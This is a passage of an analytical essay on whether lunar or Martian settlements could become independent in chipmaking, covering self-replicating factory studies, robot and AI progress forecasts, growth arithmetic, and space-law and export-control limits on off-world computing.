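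NASA's 1980 summer study, edited by Robert Freitas and William Gilbreath, turned the idea into a design. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) describes a 100-tonne seed that would take a year to unfold into a disc 120 metres across. The seed includes a 22-tonne roof of solar cells, 12 tonnes of paving robots, and at least 15 tonnes of chemical plants. Once unfolded, the factory would make 100 tonnes of its own components a year, enough for one copy.

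The number of factories would therefore double every working year. Since the first year goes on unpacking, the number after T working years would be

N = 2^(T − 1)

After ten working years, there would be 512 factories making 51,200 tonnes a year. If all the factories worked together on each new one, N factories would build the next in 1/N of a year, and there would be about 12,000 after the same ten years. The study allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because solar-powered machines stop during the lunar night.

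The team also calculated that the factory would have to process 2 to 14 kilograms of regolith for each kilogram of machinery to reach 90 per cent closure. Reaching 100 per cent would take 45 kilograms if the factory were built from only 18 chemical elements, and 2,984 if it used the 84 elements that American industry consumed. The team concluded that stopping at 90 to 95 per cent and importing the rest, including microelectronics, might be cheaper.

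The design nevertheless includes an electronics plant. The main report puts its weight at 3 tonnes, and an appendix, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, puts it at 7 tonnes. A single EUV machine now weighs 180 tonnes, though the comparison is a little unfair because the leading microprocessors of 1980 had only tens of thousands of transistors. Neither estimate of the plant's weight was based on a list of parts. The appendix estimates that proving the factory could make all its own parts would take tens of thousands of hours of analysis, which the team did not attempt.

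NASA's next leaders chose not to fund the plan, and the work that Frosch estimated would take a "decade or so" never started. Japan's space agency later drew up a similar plan, in which robots would finish a lunar station by 2024, but nobody built that either.

### Metzger's generations

In a 2012 model, Metzger and colleagues tried to avoid landing 100 tonnes at once. A small set of good machines from Earth builds a larger set of worse ones, and each later generation improves on the last. The generations in the table are two years apart, as in the main version of the model.

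| Generation | Years after first landing | What it adds | Source of electronics | Weight compared with machines from Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | Water, gases, crude metals, solar cells | Complete machines from Earth | 1 |
| **2** | 2 | More output of the same materials | Boxed electronics from Earth | 2.5 times |
| **2.5** | 4 | Plastics, rubber, some chemicals | Local resistors and capacitors, the rest from Earth | 2.5 times |
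| **3** | 6 | Larger chemical plants, building equipment | 90% local, but all chips from Earth | 1.5 times |
| **4** | 8 | Dust-free buildings, lithography machines | 95% local | 1 |
| **5** | 10 | Chips | 99% local | 1 |
| **6** | 12 | Everything else | 100% local | 1 |

Metzger and colleagues allow about 20 years for the whole process. If the factories run at full speed, the plan requires landing 41 tonnes of equipment from Earth, and the Moon ends up with 40,000 tonnes of machines and as many as 100,000 robots. At half speed, it requires landing only 12 tonnes, but the Moon ends up with just 156 tonnes of machines and 60 robots.

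The last column of the table is what Metzger and colleagues call the "crudeness factor". The first lunar metals would be weak, unrefined alloys, so parts would have to be thicker to do the same job. For example, a 300-kilogram printer would grow to 750 kilograms and take two and a half times as long to make.

The results depend heavily on printer speed and the amount of sunlight. In the model, each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, but commercial machines at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms. Solar panels might power the factory 70 per cent of the time near the lunar poles, compared with 40 per cent closer to the equator. That drop alone cut the industry's growth more than tenfold.

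Turyshev recalculated the first generation's output under harsher assumptions, including one in which a fifth of the parts fail inspection. Everything in the first set except its electronics weighs about 7.3 tonnes, so a copy 2.5 times as heavy would need 18.2 tonnes of parts. The last column below divides 18.2 tonnes by each output.

| Assumptions | Parts per year | Time to make the second generation |
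|---|---|---|
| **As published** | 24.5 tonnes | 9 months |
| **A fifth of parts rejected** | 19.6 tonnes | 11 months |
| **Power 40% of the time** | 14.0 tonnes | 16 months |
| **A fifth of the printing speed** | 4.9 tonnes | 3.7 years |
| **All three together** | 2.2 tonnes | 8 years |

Metzger and colleagues found that slow printers could stretch each generation to ten years, so six generations would take 60 years instead of 12. They propose printing moulds and casting most parts in them, which should be much faster. Casting would work for brackets and gears, but not for chips.

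### Lithography by the kilogram

In the model, a lithography machine is mainly a certain mass of parts that robots must make and assemble. Metzger and colleagues expect robots eventually to build these machines "as easily as human workers build them on Earth". But they are hard to build on Earth. ASML took 18 years to go from an EUV prototype to commercial chips, and China is still trying to catch up.

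The problem is clearest in the half-speed version, where the entire industry, including mines, refineries, power plants and chip factories, weighs less than one of ASML's EUV machines.

The model's ten-year estimate is more plausible because the first lunar lithography machines would be basic and their designers on Earth could send complete instructions. But the estimate covers only simple chips, since matching Earth's best chips would take more than the six generations in the model.

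Cheap transport may matter more than any of these corrections. The model starts with crude machines because landing good ones was expensive, but all 41 tonnes would be less than half the 100-tonne load Starship is designed to carry. A settlement supplied by Starship could skip the crude generations and import a complete production line for older chips. That might allow the first lunar chip to be made years earlier, but it would do much less to speed up independence, because the line would still need imported supplies and spare parts.

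Metzger raised some of these caveats in a later paper, *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*. He calls the modelling "simplistic" and warns that the plan could go badly wrong if machines broke down with nobody there to repair them. He estimates that it would take two to four decades of funded work and less than $60 billion for the industrial hardware, not counting a crewed outpost.

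### The robots of 2026

Metzger and colleagues took their robot forecasts from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared robots with animals. He expected "lizard-like" robots, which recognise and handle objects, by 2020; "mouse-like" robots, which learn from success and failure, by 2030; "monkey-like" robots, which can predict what others will do, by 2040; and human-like robots by 2050. The lunar industry would need mouse-like robots by the end of the process.

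Robotics is on or ahead of schedule by Moravec's definitions. By 2016, factory robots were teaching themselves to pick unfamiliar objects out of a bin, and computer programs now do much of the abstract reasoning that Moravec placed last. The company Fanuc has long had robots in Japan that build other robots, working unsupervised for up to 30 days.

Robots in space have done much less. Turyshev's October 2026 survey of the evidence describes a robot on the International Space Station that operators on the ground control to swap 100-kilogram batteries. A metal printer on the station had produced four samples by July 2026. On Earth, three NASA robots took about 100 hours, spread over several weeks, to assemble identical blocks into a structure no more than a few metres across. Turyshev puts robotic assembly and digging at about level 3 or 4 on NASA's nine-level technology readiness scale, which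 means they work in the laboratory.

Moravec's comparison of robots with animals is therefore a poor guide to when a lunar chip plant could be built. Fanuc's robots work in a building designed for them, with parts bought from suppliers and technicians nearby. A lunar robot would have to find out why a pump had seized, replace the bearing and check the repair, which no space robot has shown it can do. Other robots would have to diagnose and repair that robot in the same way.

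### Forecasts made in 2026

Turyshev thinks that with steady funding, pilot plants that process local resources and make a limited range of products are credible in 10 to 20 years. He expects an industry that can renew most of its own equipment to take further decades, and says full independence cannot yet be dated.

Part of the reason is medical, since nobody knows whether people can have healthy children in low gravity. A robotic settlement could ignore that problem but would still face the industrial ones. Turyshev argues that the earliest possible completion date is the start date plus the time needed for the longest chain of unfinished tasks, and that some of the tasks have no known duration. Making precision parts, electronics and measuring instruments without imports is among the least developed tasks.

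Growth takes time as well. If capacity grows at a rate g after replacing worn-out equipment, the time to expand from C₀ to C₁ is

t = ln(C₁/C₀) / g

A tenfold expansion takes 46 years at 5 per cent a year and 23 years at 10 per cent. Metzger and colleagues project that the industry would triple every year after their sixth generation, which would give the same expansion in about two years. The difference in growth rates accounts for much of the disagreement between the two forecasts.

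Elon Musk is more optimistic than Turyshev about settlement, though not specifically about chips. In February 2026, Musk wrote that SpaceX could potentially build a "self-growing city" on the Moon in under ten years, while one on Mars would take more than 20. SpaceX would start on the Martian city in five to seven years. He put the Moon first because ships can leave for it every ten days, so engineers could correct mistakes sooner.

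SpaceX has not kept to Musk's earlier schedules for Mars. In 2017, he planned to land cargo there in 2022 and people in 2024. According to The Space Review's *Musk’s Moon mania*, the plan in May 2025 was to send the first Starships to Mars in 2026 and 500 landers in 2033, each with 300 tons of cargo. Nine months later, SpaceX had shifted its focus to the Moon. Musk has called such schedules "aspirational". Robert Zubrin, an engineer who has campaigned for decades to settle Mars, called the new plan "nonsense", partly because the Moon lacks the resources for a self-sustaining city.

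| Forecast | Made in | What it covers | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frosch, in Freitas and Merkle** | 1979 | Developing a self-copying lunar factory | About 10 years |
| **Metzger and colleagues** | 2012 | Simple chips made on the Moon | About 10 years from first landing |
| **Metzger and colleagues** | 2012 | An industry that needs no imports | About 20 years |
| ***Space Development and Space Science Together*** | 2016 | An industry that needs no imports | 20 to 40 years of funded work |
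| **Musk, in The Space Review** | 2026 | Cities on the Moon and Mars, with no date for chips | Under 10 years and over 20 |
| **Turyshev** | 2026 | Pilot plants | 10 to 20 years |
| **Turyshev** | 2026 | Broad industrial renewal | Further decades |
| **Turyshev** | 2026 | Full independence | No date |

Turyshev's forecast is the most credible of these because it starts from what machines have done in space. If "further decades" means at least two, a broad lunar or Martian industry would appear in the late 2050s at the earliest. A plant using imported tools could make simple chips well before then, but leading chips made with local tools would probably come well after.

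### How many people it would take

Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, calculated that 110 people could survive on Mars by comparing the hours of work needed for survival with the hours the settlers have. A "sharing factor" accounts for work that serves several people, such as building something they can all use.

In a simplified example, each settler can work 2,500 hours a year and spends 1,500 of them on tasks that grow with the population, such as raising food. That leaves 1,000 hours for tasks that take the same time however many people there are, such as running a furnace. If those tasks take 110,000 hours a year, the settlement needs at least 110 people.

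A settlement would need far more people if it added a chip industry. ASML has more than 40,000 employees and TSMC more than 80,000. At 2,000 hours a year per employee, matching their labour would add 240 million hours of work a year and require about 240,000 people. That excludes the labour of ASML's 5,100 suppliers. A settlement would need far fewer chips and so fewer production workers, but developing a process takes about as much work for one factory as for ten.

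Salotti's figure of 110 settlers is for survival, so it is no guide to independence in computing. Salotti notes that the figure depends on the engineering assumptions and on how well the settlers organise themselves.

Musk has long said a self-sustaining city on Mars would need a million people, and in 2016 he expected reaching that size to take 40 to 100 years from the first flight. The figure is rough, but a city that size could at least staff something like today's chip industry without much help from robots. At a continuous growth rate of 10 per cent a year, a settlement of 1,000 people would take 69 years to reach a million.

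Metzger and colleagues replace nearly all these people with robots, but the robots need supervision. Turyshev calculates that 100 robots would take up 50 hours of operators' time a day if each needed half an hour of help. At that rate, 100,000 robots would need more than 6,000 operators working eight-hour shifts. Operators on Earth could supervise robots on the Moon, where a signal's round trip takes under three seconds, but the settlement would then depend on Earth for labour. On Mars the round trip can exceed 40 minutes, so the robots would have to work mostly on their own.

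### Why chips would come last

A settlement that wanted to save money would start by making heavy goods locally. Turyshev estimates that shielding one hectare of a Martian settlement from cosmic rays takes about 63,000 tonnes of material, or 630 deliveries of 100 tonnes each. Robots could pile up local soil instead. 100,000 AI processors with their memory weigh about 20 tonnes, so a ten-year supply at 100,000 a year would weigh little more than one EUV machine.

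Comparing costs gives the same order. Metzger and colleagues estimate that landing a kilogram near the lunar poles requires launching four kilograms to low orbit. At SpaceX's target of $185 a kilogram to orbit, delivery to the Moon would cost about $740 a kilogram. Delivering a 200-gram processor that sells for perhaps $25,000 would therefore cost about $148.

A fab the size originally planned for TSMC's first in Arizona could make the processors for about 3.6 million GPUs a year. Making them on the Moon would save about $530 million a year in delivery costs. If building the fab there added $20 billion, roughly doubling its price, the savings would take nearly 40 years to cover the difference, even ignoring interest and any higher running costs.

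Metzger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because the industry in their model never stops growing. In one version, the Moon makes everything except chips, and the weight launched from Earth grows exponentially with the industry. They conclude that within a few decades even tiny chips would become too expensive to launch.

That is eventually true, but not for a long time. Suppose a lunar industry builds 40,000 tonnes of machines a year, uses a kilogram of chips in each tonne, and triples its output every year. It would import 40 tonnes of chips in the first year and 3,240 tonnes four years later. That is more than all the world's rockets carried to orbit in 2025, but at $740 a kilogram, delivery would cost only $2.4 billion. The annual delivery cost would pass a trillion dollars after ten years, when the Moon would be producing more machinery by weight than the world now produces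 steel. Earth's fabs would probably run out of capacity before the rockets did, and the cheapest place to build more fabs would still be on Earth, near their suppliers.

Fear of a cut-off is a better reason to make chips locally, because a settlement may pay far more for security than it could save on freight. But it would probably stockpile chips first. Ten years of spare GPUs for a gigawatt of computing would cost about $4.6 billion, roughly a ninth of TSMC's budget for its first two fabs in Arizona. A fab is worthwhile only if the settlement expects the cut-off to outlast its stockpile or wants to keep adding computing power during it.

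To be safe, a settlement would also have to start building its chip industry decades before deliveries from Earth stopped, while Earth was still selling it better chips for less than it would cost to make its own. A fleet of GPUs might keep three-quarters of its capacity for ten years without spares, but a broad local industry would take several decades on Turyshev's timetable. A settlement that started only when deliveries stopped would have to finish the work with ageing robots and no imported tools.

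## Could advanced AI and robots shorten the wait to a few years?

Advanced AI and robots could greatly shorten the decades that Turyshev allows for building a broad off-world industry. Cutting the wait to a few years would also require a very large first delivery from Earth and a chipmaking process already perfected there. By that time, several countries could probably make leading chips, so a settlement could get around an embargo by buying from one of them.

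### Robots that build robots

A country that builds more factories today also needs more workers, which it cannot manufacture. If robots could do the work, factories would produce their own labour force. Robots would build mines, power stations and factories, which would supply the parts for more robots.

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, predicts that AI and robots will speed up industry in three stages. At first AI would direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and with today's physical technology the robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year. In the last stage, extremely small machines, which nobody has built, would assemble almost any structure that physics allows. A settlement would have to skip the first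 stage because it would have few workers for AI to direct.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also arrives at about a year, using US government statistics. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. Binder's data record what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017 and what equipment and buildings each one held. The method extends the input-output condition that Turyshev applies to settlements. In simplified form, everything left over after running the industries and replacing worn-out equipment goes into expanding them all at the same rate g:

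x − Ax = gBx

x and A mean the same as before, and B gives the equipment each industry needs per unit of annual output. The doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 / g. For the industry to double in a year, every 100 tonnes of machinery must therefore produce about 69 tonnes of new machinery a year, beyond what the industry uses up.

The American economy grows much more slowly than that because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces old equipment. Binder estimates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. Robots and their chips are such a small share of the total that making them ten times as expensive would hardly change the doubling time. Binder assumes 2017 production methods and thinks the true rate would be higher because robots would allow better methods.

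Construction delays slow growth less than one might expect. If new equipment takes L years to build, and the industry would grow at a rate g₀ without any delay, its actual rate g satisfies

g × e^(gL) = g₀

An industry that would double every year without construction delays would double every 1.6 years if construction took one year. That fits Binder's finding that the doubling time stays well under two years with realistic delays. If everything took four years to build, about as long as TSMC's first fab in Arizona, the doubling time would be 2.7 years. Growth continues because the industry can start more projects each year than it did the year before.

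Growth would be slower in the first few years. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after AGI arrives and two years to double again. Others foresee much faster growth later. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss both a case for weekly doubling and the limits that natural resources would impose.

### From 1,000 tonnes to a million

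Suppose a settlement starts with 1,000 tonnes of industry, or ten Starship loads, and wants to grow it to a million tonnes, which takes about ten doublings. Suppose also that its engineers need ten years to develop a working chip line, however fast the rest of its industry grows.

| Doubling time | Time to reach a million tonnes, ignoring chips | Importing chips until the chip line works | No imported chips, so the chip line comes first |
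|---|---|---|---|
| **One month** | 10 months | 10 years | 10 years 10 months |
| **One year** | 10 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| **Five years** | 50 years | 50 years | 60 years |

With imported chips, growth and development happen at the same time, and the settlement is finished when the slower of the two is done. Without imports, new robots have no processors until development is finished, so growth has to wait and the two times add up. If development takes ten years, speeding up growth from yearly to monthly doubling saves more than nine years without imports and nothing with them. If AI cut development to two years, an importing settlement that doubled monthly would finish in two years, but one that doubled yearly would still need ten.

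Monthly doubling could not last long in any case. After 56 months the machines would outweigh the Moon.

Rapid growth also uses up a stockpile of chips quickly. If each tonne of machinery contains a kilogram of chips, reaching a million tonnes takes about 1,000 tonnes of chips, or another ten Starship loads. Doubling again takes as many chips as all the growth before it, so a settlement that doubled every month would gain only one more month of growth by storing twice as many chips.

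Landing more equipment at the start is a surer way to save time. A settlement that began with 100,000 tonnes, or 1,000 Starship loads, would need only 3.3 doublings to reach a million tonnes. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over three years, though the settlement would still have to wait for the chip line.

### What AI can already do

AI has improved fastest at software. The evaluation group METR found that AI's "time horizon" is doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A model with a time horizon of ten hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. The best models managed about one hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued for another 22 months, they would reach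 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work.

The trend is more certain than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR misjudged how long people take to do the tasks.

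Real work seems to be harder than the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. On a steady exponential trend, a factor of 33 is a delay of only about 18 months, but Naam finds that the gap is widening.

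None of this measures physical work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its earlier set of tasks as mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a computer can check. The people in the comparison are also new to each task, whereas an engineer in a fab may have years of experience with the same machines.

AI models do worse when a task depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also takes judgement to decide which of several possible causes is ruining a fab's wafers, although the fab can eventually check the answer.

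AI is already speeding up the development of AI. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR had unusual access to the company, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz gives the range of uncertainty for the speedup as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

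Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers have become about ten times as productive, while the rate of progress, even in software, has only doubled. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so for the overall rate to double, they must be arriving two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Cotra settles on about ten times because the remaining ideas are harder to find.

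Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that this acceleration will soon lead to a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving itself very rapidly with a fixed supply of chips. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), that the chance of one in the next three years is perhaps 10 to 20 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project puts it at over 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If robots could do all the work from 2040, and a settlement already had 1,000 tonnes of industry doubling every year, it would reach a million tonnes in 2050.

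### What robots can already do

The evidence on physical work is thinner and less impressive. In *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Salvador (2026) reports that the robot maker Figure tested its humanoid robots in 30 homes they had never been in, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. The robots completed the whole task in 56 per cent of trials, while a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour did so in 9 per cent. That is rapid progress, but a robot that fails nearly half the time could not run a factory without help, and factory work includes harder tasks than these, such as changing a seal in a vacuum pump.

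The carmaker BMW is also expanding its tests of humanoid robots in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and Leipzig, according to eWeek's *BMW's Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026). In August, Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reported that people were still faster than such robots. Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will control robots at roughly human speed in simple jobs such as folding laundry.

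Robot production is also growing. The Chinese company UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou in September and aims to build more than 10,000 humanoid and wheeled robots a year there, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). Binder expects production to reach tens of millions of robots within a few years of AGI, at least 1,000 times the plant's target. Price is unlikely to be the obstacle. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour. Landing a 70-kilogram robot on the Moon would add about $52,000, at the $740 a kilogram estimated earlier.

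In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI: better software, better chip technology and the production of more chips. A settlement could receive new software and chip designs by radio, but it would need machinery to produce more chips. The evidence from 2026 is weakest for this third loop.

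### Objections to a fast chip industry

Faster thinking does not make an experiment finish sooner. A leading chip takes over three months to pass through a fab, so engineers can learn from at most about four complete, successive runs a year. Suppose developing a chip process takes ten years, half spent on analysis and design and half on waiting for equipment and test wafers. AI that did the analysis and design ten times faster would cut the total to 5.5 years, and AI that did it 100 times faster would save only about five months more. Cotra's estimate shows the same effect in software, where experiments need only computers.

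Supporters of rapid growth can reply that AI would wait less because it could simulate many experiments, test single steps in a few days and run hundreds of trials at once. This is plausible, but running that many trials at once takes many machines, and those are on Earth.

AI might overcome the problem of tacit knowledge more completely. TSMC had to fly technicians to Arizona, but if an AI system learned to diagnose faults in one fab, its owner could copy it to every other fab within hours, including one on Mars. But the system would first have to learn from a working production line, probably with the cooperation of TSMC or one of its few competitors.

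Binder is not very worried about shortages of rare inputs, because mining is only about 1 per cent of output. If mining took ten times as much effort, it would take up about 9 per cent of the economy's total, and growth would slow only slightly. If it took 100 times as much, it would take up half, and the economy's doubling time would roughly double. On the Moon, the increase may be closer to 100 times. NASA's 1980 team estimated that a factory using the full range of industrial elements would have to process 66 times as much regolith as one designed around 18 of them. A settlement could avoid most of this extra effort by importing small amounts of the scarcest elements.

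The lack of suppliers is the most serious objection for a settlement. Binder's doubling time applies to an economy that already contains hundreds of industries in the right proportions. A settlement's first 1,000 tonnes would weigh as much as five or six EUV machines, leaving nothing for mines, power or the rest of the fab. The American statistics also group EUV machines with other chipmaking equipment, although no number of etching machines can replace one. They can therefore show rapid growth in an economy that lacks an essential tool, a weakness they share with closure by mass.

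Binder argues that even if robots could do only 19 tasks out of 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because the people they replaced could move to the remaining task. A robotic settlement has no people to move. It could keep growing by importing whatever it could not make, but it would still depend on Earth for those goods.

### Earth's chokepoints might fail first

AI that could build a chip industry on the Moon could almost certainly build one on Earth sooner, because suppliers, a power grid and a large market in used machines would be close by. China would be an obvious place to start, though Binder argues that an automated economy could be built "almost anywhere" and that many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base.

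Using one of their methods, AI Futures Project and The Substrate estimate that China will have commercial EUV machines between 2037 and 2039. If AI halved the remaining time from the end of 2026, the date would move to about 2032. A lunar project with the same AI would still have to adapt the machines, ship them or build them locally, and find a local source for everything they consume. Competitors to ASML may also appear in other countries. Start-ups discussed on the podcast Unsupervised Learning are trying to challenge the company with lithography based on atoms or X-rays.

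Once several rival countries could make leading chips, an American or Dutch refusal to sell would have little effect on a settlement, because the settlement could order from someone else. The settlement would also have less reason to build its own fab. A government worried about losing its leverage over the supply should therefore pay more attention to new fabs and toolmakers on Earth than to factories on the Moon.

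The country with the best AI might not be the first to want to stop relying on imported chips, or the first to manage it. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance. Such a state could order land cleared and factories built without waiting for planning permission or public consent. If it could also buy, copy or steal good enough AI, it might overcome a chokepoint in chip supply within a few years.

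This argument assumes that governments would let whoever has the AI use it freely on Earth, and they might not. Binder thinks a ban would be hard to sustain, because the work would move to a more permissive country and make it rich. But if all the major powers agreed to limit automated industry or chip production, and could enforce the limits on Earth, a site beyond their reach would become much more valuable. If a million tonnes of machinery in space doubled every year while industry on Earth stood still, after 11 years it would outweigh all the steel the world now makes in a year. The settlement would need to land its seed factory and the essential chip tools before the agreement took effect, or persuade some government to let them leave.

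Shortages of land and power are weaker reasons to move a chip industry. A terawatt of computing, which SpaceX hopes one day to add every year, would need around 100,000 square kilometres of solar farms, an area about the size of Iceland. That is a strong reason to put data centres in space, but the fabs could stay on Earth. A fab the size TSMC originally planned for its first Arizona plant draws a few hundred megawatts at most, while the GPUs it could supply in a year would draw about 6,000 megawatts.

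A settlement could still depend on Earth for chips even when no single country could cut off its supply. If ten countries made leading chips, none could enforce an embargo alone, but a war or disaster that stopped launches would cut the settlement off from all ten. Its owners might build a chip industry to guard against that, even long after buying from another country had become an easier way around export controls. AI would make the industry cheaper, because copies of the systems that ran fabs on Earth could run the settlement's fab.

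## What control would Earth keep without its hold on supply?

A settlement that made its own chips would still have owners, and most of them would be citizens or companies of some country on Earth. Governments could therefore claim legal authority over it, mainly under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, Russia and China have all joined. The treaty was not written with factories on the Moon in mind, and it is unclear how several of its rules would apply to one.

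### Who governs a computer in space

Under Article II, no state can claim territory in space, so the Moon cannot become part of any country. The treaty ties authority to people and objects instead. Article VI makes each state responsible for its companies' activities in space, and requires the "appropriate" state to authorise and continually supervise them. Under Article VIII, a state that registers an object launched into space keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it and its personnel.

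These rules work fairly well for a computing satellite. If SpaceX launched an AI1 and the United States registered it, American law would apply, and the US government could order SpaceX to switch the satellite off. Selling it to a foreign company would not by itself change the registration, so the buyer might be subject to both US law and its own country's law.

A government can fine a company from its own country that runs AI systems in orbit, or seize the company's property on the ground. JURIST's opinion piece *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) therefore goes too far when it argues that such systems "cannot be easily shut down, sanctioned, or inspected". The claim is more accurate for other countries. India's privacy law might cover an Indian user's data on an American satellite, but an Indian court could not seize the hardware.

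Inspectors would have more rights on the Moon or Mars than in orbit. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens installations there to representatives of other member states, with reasonable notice and "on a basis of reciprocity". Inspectors could see whether a settlement had a fab, but they could not easily tell what its computers were doing. They would usually need at least six months to reach Mars, so a settlement there would have at least that much warning.

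A chip made on the Moon from local silicon is a harder case, because nobody launched it. If an American company had shipped the fab from Earth, US jurisdiction over the fab would probably cover the work inside. But if robots had built the fab from lunar metal, neither the fab nor the chip would be a launched object. Article VIII mentions objects "constructed on a celestial body" only in a sentence about ownership, and only as examples of launched objects. The phrase most naturally describes a base that astronauts assemble from parts they brought with them.

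Article VI fills much of this gap because it covers activities regardless of where the equipment came from. An American company making chips on the Moon would need US authorisation even if all its machines were made there. This authority would fail if the owners no longer belonged to any member state, or if their government chose not to supervise them. Under Article XVI, a government can also leave the treaty by giving a year's notice.

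### Why a launch is not an export

US export controls largely exempt launches. Under US launch law (51 U.S.C. 50919(f)), a payload does not become an export "because of the launch". Ground Based Space Matters' *ITAR and the FAA's Exclusive Licensing Jurisdiction* (2020) traces this policy to the Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984. The first private rocket companies had needed approval under arms export rules, which a House committee found caused confusion and unnecessary burdens. Congress wanted a single system of launch licences instead.

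The export regulations also exempt launches into space. BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* covers commercial goods, including AI chips, and eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports* covers arms. An American company could therefore launch 100,000 GPUs from Florida to its own lunar base without an export licence. Shipping them first to a launch site in another country would be an export.

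A change of owner can count as an export even if the satellite stays in the same orbit. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), it does so when someone in the United States transfers the registration, control or ownership of a commercial spacecraft to a buyer from China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* (2016) applies the same test to sellers elsewhere. For buyers from other countries, the rules cover only spacecraft that supply, assemble or service other spacecraft. A French company could buy a computing satellite in orbit without triggering these rules, but buying a robot that repairs satellites would trigger them. Under the stricter arms rules in CustomsMobile's *§ 120.50*, transferring a satellite on the arms list to any foreign buyer is an export.

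Chips sold separately from a spacecraft may be a loophole. Suppose an American settlement on the Moon sold a crate of GPUs to a Chinese one nearby. The regulations cover transfers of spacecraft, and they define the other controlled transfers as movements from one foreign country to another or within one. The sale would fit neither description. If the settlements had agreed to the sale before launch, BIS could argue that the whole journey was a shipment to a foreign buyer, but its case would be weaker if they agreed to it years later.

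Renting out computing raises a similar problem. An American operator that launched its satellites from Texas could perhaps rent them to a Chinese company without breaking the BIS rule of November 2026, though no court or regulator has yet had to decide. The rule seems suited to orbit because it depends on where the customer has its headquarters. But as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains, the operator needs a licence for the export, re-export or in-country transfer of the chips, and a launch from the United States is none of these. BIS also describes the rule as a response to data centres "in third countries", which would not include satellites in orbit.

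If an AI1 satellite had Colossus 2's ratio of compute to power, it would hold about 140 H100-equivalents, so six linked satellites would exceed the rule's threshold of about 760 H200s.

Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* proposes treating a US-licensed satellite as American soil for export control and data privacy, much as a ship follows the law of the country whose flag it flies. The data on board would count as domestic as long as hardware controls kept foreign users out. Regulators would then have a basis for treating foreign access to the satellite like foreign access to a data centre in Texas. The proposal would do little to control an unregistered and unlicensed factory on the Moon.

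### Licences to launch and transmit

The launch licence is a stronger control than the export licence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches from the United States, and American companies need its approval to launch from other countries too. The government can stop a payload that would endanger national security or foreign policy interests. It could therefore block the launch of a lithography machine even though the launch would not be an export.

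But the government can use this power only before the cargo leaves. A settlement that already had its tools would lose nothing if the FAA refused its next application, unless it still needed spare parts or materials. It could also use another country's rockets.

Control through radio licences lasts longer, because a satellite needs its frequencies throughout its life. An orbital data centre that lost its FCC licence might lose its American customers. A settlement training models for its own use would have no customers on Earth to lose, and it could communicate by laser, which needs no radio licence. But the countries hosting its ground stations could still close them.

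### Location checks

Governments and chipmakers are also trying to control chips after they have been sold. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. It uses server data and signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

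Signal delay works as evidence because nothing travels faster than light. If a computer at a known location sends a chip a question and receives the answer after a time t, the chip can be no farther away than

d = c × t / 2

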